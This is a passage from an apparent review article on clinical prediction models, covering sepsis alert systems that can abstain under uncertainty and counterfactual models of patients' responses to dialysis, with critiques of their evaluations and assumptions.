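The device uses 115 inputs from the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications and medical history. It outputs a single flag, "Sepsis Risk High", with a summary of factors that may have contributed. The public summary of the clearance describes no interval, confidence level or "uncertain" category. The FDA compared the device to an existing product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which gives a risk score and one of four risk categories.

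Bayesian Health tested the device on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Physicians decided which patients had sepsis, except where computerized screening had already ruled it out. The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic encounters (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset and raised no flag in 89.5% of the encounters without sepsis. The company had set a target of more than 80% for the lower end of each figure's 95% confidence interval. The first figure missed the target, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA cleared the device based on its overall performance.

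False alerts remained common. Of the device's 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, a positive predictive value of 11.7%. Only about 3% of the encounters involved sepsis, and even a fairly accurate test produces many false positives when a condition is that rare. If each encounter is counted once, the device correctly flagged 185 septic encounters and falsely flagged 784 without sepsis, so about one in five was correct. A flag raised after sepsis had begun could also count as correct, so these figures do not show how much warning the device gives.

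The company also tested how missing inputs and "feature imputation" affected the device's scores. The term suggests that the device fills in at least some missing values with estimates, a practice Soleimani and colleagues criticised in 2017. The summary doesn't include the results of those tests or an explanation of how the algorithm handles the resulting uncertainty.

### Systems that act on uncertainty

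In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe COMPOSER, a separate neural network from the University of California San Diego that does flag cases where it cannot make a reliable prediction. It compares each new case with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the case is too different from both sets, COMPOSER labels it "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. A case can be indeterminate because the patient is unusual, the data contain errors or too many values are missing.

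Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from two hospital systems. In intensive care, it rejected 25% to 28% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 12% to 14% of those from patients approaching sepsis. In emergency departments, the rates were 14% to 16% and 7% to 10%, respectively.

On intensive care patients from the second hospital system, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. The share of alarms that were correct was nearly the same, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. If both measures count the same alarms, correct alarms must have fallen almost as steeply as false ones, perhaps because COMPOSER alerted less often about each patient. COMPOSER also processes its inputs differently from the simpler network,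 so rejecting unfamiliar cases may account for only part of the reduction in false alarms.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 adults with sepsis at two emergency departments before and after nurses began receiving COMPOSER's alerts. Deployment was associated with a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths from sepsis. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from other changes over the same period. The study began in January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the patients and the pressures on staff were changing quickly.

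Stronger evidence about sepsis alerts is scarce. Only three of the 11 studies in the systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) looked at real-world outcomes, not just accuracy. In one, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. That trial compared an alert with no alert, and measuring the value of uncertainty estimates would require a trial in which both groups had the same prediction model but only one group's system could abstain.

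A newer version of COMPOSER gathers more information when its prediction is uncertain. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a range of risk scores in which alerts are rarely correct. For patients in that range, a language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pulmonary embolism. As in Chow's rule, the range is the same for every patient, regardless of data quality.

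SepsisLab, which Changchang Yin and colleagues described in 2024, is closer to the 2017 model. It estimates how uncertainty about missing values affects the predicted risk. Unlike the 2017 rule, it also recommends which test to order next when a patient may be at high risk but has few measurements.

### The risk of staying silent

Benjamin Kompa, Jasper Snoek and Andrew Beam argue in *Second opinion needed* (2021) that, to be safe for hospital use, medical prediction systems must be able to indicate when a prediction is too uncertain to rely on. Without that warning, a clinician may trust an unreliable prediction too much instead of examining the patient or seeking another opinion.

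An abstention can leave a sick patient without an alert. This is most dangerous if the screen looks the same when the system abstains as when it rates the patient as safe. TREWS places an icon beside patients who have an alert, and Henry and colleagues describe no separate mark for patients whose alert the system has suppressed. Staff could reasonably take the absence of an icon as reassurance. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that ordinary risk scores pose a similar problem, because a patient with many missing values may get a low score that creates false confidence. They argue that an explicit "indeterminate" label would reduce this danger.

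Their results suggest that abstention need not cause a system to overlook many sick patients. In the median cohort, COMPOSER rejected every relevant time window for 1.1% of patients with sepsis, so it would have made no prediction for them when a warning was useful. For most of the others, abstaining only delayed a prediction, although delays can also be harmful in sepsis.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how clinicians should treat a case labeled indeterminate differently from a low-risk one, and suggest that some cases could prompt additional laboratory tests. In their emergency department data, about one in seven time windows from patients without sepsis was indeterminate. If each led to a blood test or bedside check, the label could burden staff as much as the false alerts it was meant to prevent.

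## How the treatment model estimates response to a changing dose

After an alert identifies a patient in danger, the clinician still has to choose a treatment. Soleimani and colleagues built their second 2017 model, the one with Adarsh Subbaswamy, to estimate how a patient would respond to different treatments. For example, a patient with failing kidneys might receive three hours of dialysis, in which a machine filters waste from the blood, every other day. The clinician might want to know how the patient's creatinine would change with daily sessions or with gentler dialysis around the clock.

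Statisticians write the level a patient would reach under treatment schedule a as a potential outcome, Y[a]. Each patient has one potential outcome for every schedule, and the effect of switching from schedule a to schedule b is Y[b] − Y[a]. The record contains only the outcome of the schedule the patient received. The others are counterfactual, so a model has to infer them from other patients or from other periods of the same patient's stay.

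### How treatment habits mislead a predictor

An ordinary predictor learns what usually happened to similar patients, including the effects of their usual treatment. In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) discuss a model that predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. Hospital policy was to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, they would have missed the treatment that made the prediction low.

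Schulam and Saria's alternative, the Counterfactual Gaussian Process, includes the effect of each past treatment in the patient's expected curve. A user can then forecast the curve under any future sequence of treatments, including none. An ordinary forecast averages over the treatments that staff would probably give next, so it changes when their habits change.

Schulam and Saria tested this on simulated 24-hour records of a health marker that each treatment raised for two hours. They trained both kinds of model on records from each of three treatment policies, A, B and C, and scored the same test patients at hour 12. Only policy C violated the new model's assumptions. The table compares the models trained under B and C with those trained under A.

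| Training policy and model | Average change in risk score | Rank agreement with policy A | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, ordinary | 0.083 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| B, counterfactual | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| C, ordinary | 0.162 | 0.640 | 0.806 |
| C, counterfactual | 0.128 | 0.562 | 0.829 |

Under policy B, the ordinary model changed a patient's score by about eight points out of 100, though nothing about the patient had changed. The counterfactual model's scores barely changed. Under policy C, the counterfactual model lost most of that advantage, and its ranking of patients changed even more than the ordinary model's.

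### The assumptions behind a counterfactual

The strongest assumption is that no unrecorded factor, called an unmeasured confounder, affects both the treatment and the outcome. Formally, given the recorded history, the choice and timing of treatment are independent of the potential outcomes. Suppose doctors start dialysis early in patients who are breathless from excess fluid, but never record the breathlessness. If those patients' kidneys are also failing faster, their creatinine will rise faster than that of apparently similar patients, and dialysis will look less effective than it is.

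A recorded confounder biases the estimate less than an unrecorded one because the model can adjust for it, but adjusting is harder when treatment is repeated over time. Yesterday's dialysis affects today's creatinine, which in turn influences whether the patient gets dialysis tomorrow. Researchers call this time-dependent confounding.

The estimates also depend on three other assumptions. Consistency means that the observed outcome equals the potential outcome for the treatment given, which becomes doubtful if one treatment label covers several procedures. Overlap means that patients with a given history had some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. The third assumption is that the timing of measurements carries no hidden information about the outcome, a condition close to missing at random. Schulam and Saria point out that researchers cannot test their assumptions statistically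 and must judge them from medical knowledge.

### Separating the response from everything else

The Counterfactual Gaussian Process treats a treatment as an event with a type and a time. Dialysis can run for hours at a changing rate, so Soleimani and colleagues represent each treatment j by a dose curve x_j(t). They then write signal d as a sum of four parts:

y_d(t) = Σ_j R_jd(t) + φ_d(t) + f_d(t) + ε_d(t)

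R_jd is the response to treatment j. The trend φ_d is a linear regression on time and patient characteristics such as age. The term f_d models the remaining variation with Gaussian processes, as in the event model but with only one shared curve. The last term is Gaussian noise.

The response starts from an impulse response, the curve by which a signal rises and fades after one brief unit dose:

h(t) = ab/(b − a) · (e^(−at) − e^(−bt)), for t ≥ 0

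The positive rates a and b set how quickly the effect builds and fades. To handle a longer treatment, the model treats the dose curve as a series of brief doses, starts a scaled copy of h at each one and adds the copies together. This operation is a convolution:

ρ(t) = ∫ x(τ) h(t − τ) dτ

Urea nitrogen and creatinine respond to dialysis in similar ways, while heart rate may respond differently or hardly at all. The model therefore mixes a response ρ_j0 that all the signals share with a response ρ_jd specific to one signal:

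R_jd(t) = χ_jd [ψ_jd ρ_j0(t) + (1 − ψ_jd) ρ_jd(t)]

The coefficient χ sets the direction and size of the effect, and ψ, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the shared curve and the signal's own curve. The prior on ψ favors values near 0 or 1, so each signal mostly follows one of the two curves. Each patient has a separate χ, ψ, a and b. Population-level priors pull these toward typical values, which helps when a patient has few measurements.

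A user forecasts under another schedule by replacing the dose curve and recalculating the convolution. The trend and the Gaussian process stay the same, so they cancel when the user compares two schedules, leaving only the response to the difference between the two dose curves. Soleimani and colleagues use point estimates for all the response parameters, so the model can quantify uncertainty in future creatinine levels but not in how far additional dialysis would lower them.

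### Two schedules with the same total dose

Take a = 0.2 and b = 0.6 per hour, close to the values for one treatment in the paper's simulation. The constant ab/(b − a) is then 0.3, and the effect of a brief dose peaks after about 2.7 hours. Under a constant dose of 1, the response after t hours is

ρ(t) = 1 − 1.5e^(−0.2t) + 0.5e^(−0.6t)

If the dose stops after 20 hours, the response from then on is ρ(t) − ρ(t − 20). The table compares this schedule with one that delivers the same total dose in 10 hours.

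| Hours from start | Dose of 1 for 20 hours | Dose of 2 for 10 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

With χ = −2 mg/dl, the first schedule would lower creatinine by about 0.9 mg/dl after five hours, 1.9 mg/dl at the end of treatment, and 1.0 mg/dl five hours later. The shorter schedule would produce a deeper drop that has mostly worn off by hour 20.

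These calculations depend on two properties, linearity and time-invariance. Linearity means that doubling the dose doubles the response, and that the responses to several treatments add up. This rules out saturation, where a higher dose stops helping, and drugs that strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Time-invariance means that the same dose has the same effect whenever the patient receives it. This rules out tolerance, where the body responds less with repeated use, and cases where a patient responds differently on day ten because the illness has changed.

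The assumption of linearity is questionable for dialysis. A dialysis machine removes urea roughly in proportion to the level in the blood, so a session lowers a high level by more than a low one and becomes less effective as it proceeds. In the model, the area under the response curve depends only on the total dose, so the two schedules in the table have the same cumulative effect. Real dialysis would probably remove more waste at the slower pace. This is a serious weakness in a model meant to compare dialysis schedules.

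The impulse response also fades to zero, so the model cannot represent a permanent treatment effect. Schulam and Saria allowed for lasting effects in their own dialysis model by adding a second response that levels off instead of fading.

### The simulation

Soleimani and colleagues first tested whether the model could recover responses they had built into artificial data. They simulated 50 patients with two signals each, averaging 50 irregular readings per signal. The first treatment ran continuously from time 40 to time 60 and pushed the two signals in opposite directions. The second treatment consisted of five separate doses and affected only the first signal. In the patient whose curves they plotted, the model correctly separated the effects of the two treatments and attributed the second treatment's effect to a signal-specific response.

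The true and estimated values of a and b had correlations between 0.92 and 0.98. These correlations come from plots that sort the true values and the estimates separately and then compare the two lists, so shuffling the estimates among patients would not change them. High correlations show that the true values and the estimates have similarly shaped distributions, but not that the model matched the right value to the right patient.

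The simulation was also an easy case for causal inference. Every patient received the same treatments at the same times, so no patient's condition influenced the treatment and there was no confounding to remove. The simulated responses had exactly the mathematical form the model assumes.

### The dialysis study

Soleimani and colleagues tested the model on records from 67 MIMIC-II patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Some received intermittent dialysis, typically in three-hour sessions three times a week, and others received continuous dialysis. The model tracked six signals: urea nitrogen, creatinine, potassium, calcium, heart rate and blood pressure. It learned from the first 70% of each patient's record, about 11 days on average, and forecast the rest.

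The researchers compared the treatment model with BART, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and an LSTM, a neural network that passes information from one time step to the next. The treatment model had lower error than both when predicting one to seven days ahead. Among patients who received dialysis during the forecast period, its seven-day error was 15% lower than BART's and 8% lower than the LSTM's.

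Some of that gain may come from how the researchers set up the alternatives. Both alternatives used six-hour blocks, filled empty blocks with the last value, and modeled each signal separately. The researchers trained them to predict one block ahead, so a seven-day forecast required 28 steps, and errors could accumulate because each step used the previous prediction as input. The comparison also did not include the same model without its treatment response, so the contribution of that component is unknown. Schulam and Saria did make a similar comparison in their dialysis study of 428 patients. Their model's average error for creatinine was 0.39 over the first 24 hours, 0.07 lower than that of a version without treatment effects.

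Soleimani and colleagues also calculated a maximum effect for each signal by multiplying χ by the highest dose the patient received. The table gives the averages across patients.

| Signal | Estimated maximum effect of dialysis |
| --- | --- |
| Urea nitrogen | −5.14 (p = 0.015) |
| Creatinine | −3.39 (p = 0.065) |
| Calcium | 2.03 |
| Heart rate | 1.48 |
| Potassium | −0.57 |
| Blood pressure | −0.08 |

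The two waste products fall, as expected, though the result for creatinine does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-values may also be too favourable, because the population priors pull the patients' estimates toward one another, while the test assumes those estimates are independent. Soleimani and colleagues conclude that dialysis affects the four substances in the blood more than the two vital signs, which matches medical knowledge. Their figures do not fully support this, because the estimate for potassium is smaller in size than the one for heart rate, even though one purpose of dialysis is to control potassium.

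They also report that the effects on urea nitrogen and creatinine differed significantly between continuous and intermittent dialysis, which they attribute to the more aggressive dosing of short sessions. But the maximum effect includes the highest dose by definition, so a treatment with a higher peak dose would show a larger maximum effect even if patients responded identically to each unit of the dose.

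### Why accurate forecasts do not settle the counterfactual

The dialysis study checked forecasts only under the treatments that patients actually received. Suppose creatinine falls by 2 mg/dl after dialysis. The model could attribute the whole fall to treatment, or half to treatment and half to the kidneys recovering on their own. Both versions fit the record equally well and could forecast well as long as doctors keep to the same schedule. But they give different predictions of what would happen without dialysis, which the model is supposed to estimate.

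Soleimani and colleagues rely on priors to separate the shared components from the signal-specific ones, and say that guaranteeing the correct separation would need new methods. They also note that causal estimates require assumptions that are generally untestable. In this study the assumption about confounders is hard to accept, because doctors also start dialysis for excess fluid or acid in the blood, and none of the six signals measures either directly.

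Schulam and Saria likewise could not measure the accuracy of their "what if" forecasts. They said this would require prospective experimental data from intensive care. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about a more recent method, warning against reading good forecasts on MIMIC-III, a later version of the same database, as proof of individual treatment effects.

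The dialysis study reports only the error of the best estimates, not how often the model's intervals contained the later measurements. The model's uncertainty estimates therefore remain untested, even for the treatments patients received.

### Neural successors

Later researchers mostly replaced the fixed response curve with neural networks. *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (Bica, Alaa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Counterfactual Recurrent Network. It summarises a patient's history in a form that helps predict the outcome but makes it hard for a second network to predict which treatment came next. This is meant to break the link between history and treatment that causes confounding.

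Bica and colleagues criticise the 2017 model for its strong structural assumptions and for poorly handling effects that vary with patients' baseline characteristics. The second criticism is partly fair. The 2017 model estimates an individual response for each patient but does not relate it to age or diagnosis, so before a patient's first dialysis it can predict little more than a typical response. Their own network is also limited, because it works in fixed time steps and uses a list of treatments instead of a continuous range of doses.

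Seedat, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous-Time Modeling of Counterfactual Outcomes Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, removed the fixed time steps. Their model, TE-CDE, describes the patient's hidden state with a differential equation and adjusts the state's path as new measurements arrive. On simulated lung tumours with irregular check-ups, it had lower error than the Counterfactual Recurrent Network. To estimate uncertainty, they repeated each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much the results varied. When they excluded the most variable predictions, the remaining ones had lower average error.

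In *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation*, Hess, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of test that the 2017 paper lacks, counting how often intervals with a stated probability of 95% to 99% contained the simulated outcome. TE-CDE's intervals often fell short of the stated probability, while those of their own Bayesian model almost always met it and were narrower. They also found that withholding TE-CDE's most uncertain estimates of treatment effects worked little better than withholding estimates at random. Seedat and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result, but they measured errors in predicted outcomes instead of treatment effects.

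Hess and colleagues criticize the 2017 model and related methods for strong assumptions about the outcome, limited scalability and a design unsuited to several outcomes at once. The last criticism does not fit the 2017 model, which follows six signals jointly. The concern about scale is more reasonable because, although the model uses the same kind of fast approximation as the event model, its largest test had 67 patients.

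Balancing the histories may not remove confounding either. Hess and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Stabilized Neural Prediction of Potential Outcomes in Continuous Time*, argue that TE-CDE would remain biased even with unlimited data. Their model, SCIP-Net, uses inverse propensity weighting instead. A patient who received a treatment given to only one in ten similar patients counts ten times as much in training, which offsets doctors' treatment habits. Because a few very large weights can make the results unstable, the method also scales the weights down. On real intensive care histories with simulated treatments and outcomes, SCIP-Net's error two hours ahead was 0.63, compared with 0.78 for TE-CDE, although both varied by about 0.15 between runs.

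All these neural models treat each treatment as given or not given, or as one option from a list. *Beyond the ATE* (2025) models effects over both dose and time, but for a population and for a treatment given at a single point. Großmann, Selby and Vollmer (2026) come closer to the 2017 idea in *ORCA*. One version also convolves a dose curve with a response curve, but a neural network learns the response curve's shape instead of assuming two exponentials. In a simulation of insulin and blood glucose, they let the response vary with each patient's changing sensitivity to insulin, which the 2017 model can't do because it assumes a time-invariant response. The estimated effects approached the true ones as measurements became more frequent.

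Großmann and colleagues did not solve the problem of attribution. They warn that if a model's structure does not match the real mechanism, its causal estimates can be badly wrong while its fit to the data hardly changes. They tested ORCA only on synthetic data, and they propose measuring uncertainty by repeating the estimate on resampled measurements.

The review *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) calls hidden confounding a central unresolved issue, because an unrecorded worsening of the illness can lead to both stronger treatment and a worse outcome. *Estimating causal effects of continuous-time dynamic treatments with unmeasured confounders* (2026) addresses this problem for doses that change over time. Its outcome is a single measurement at the end of the study, so it does not address how a patient's creatinine would rise and fall during the study.
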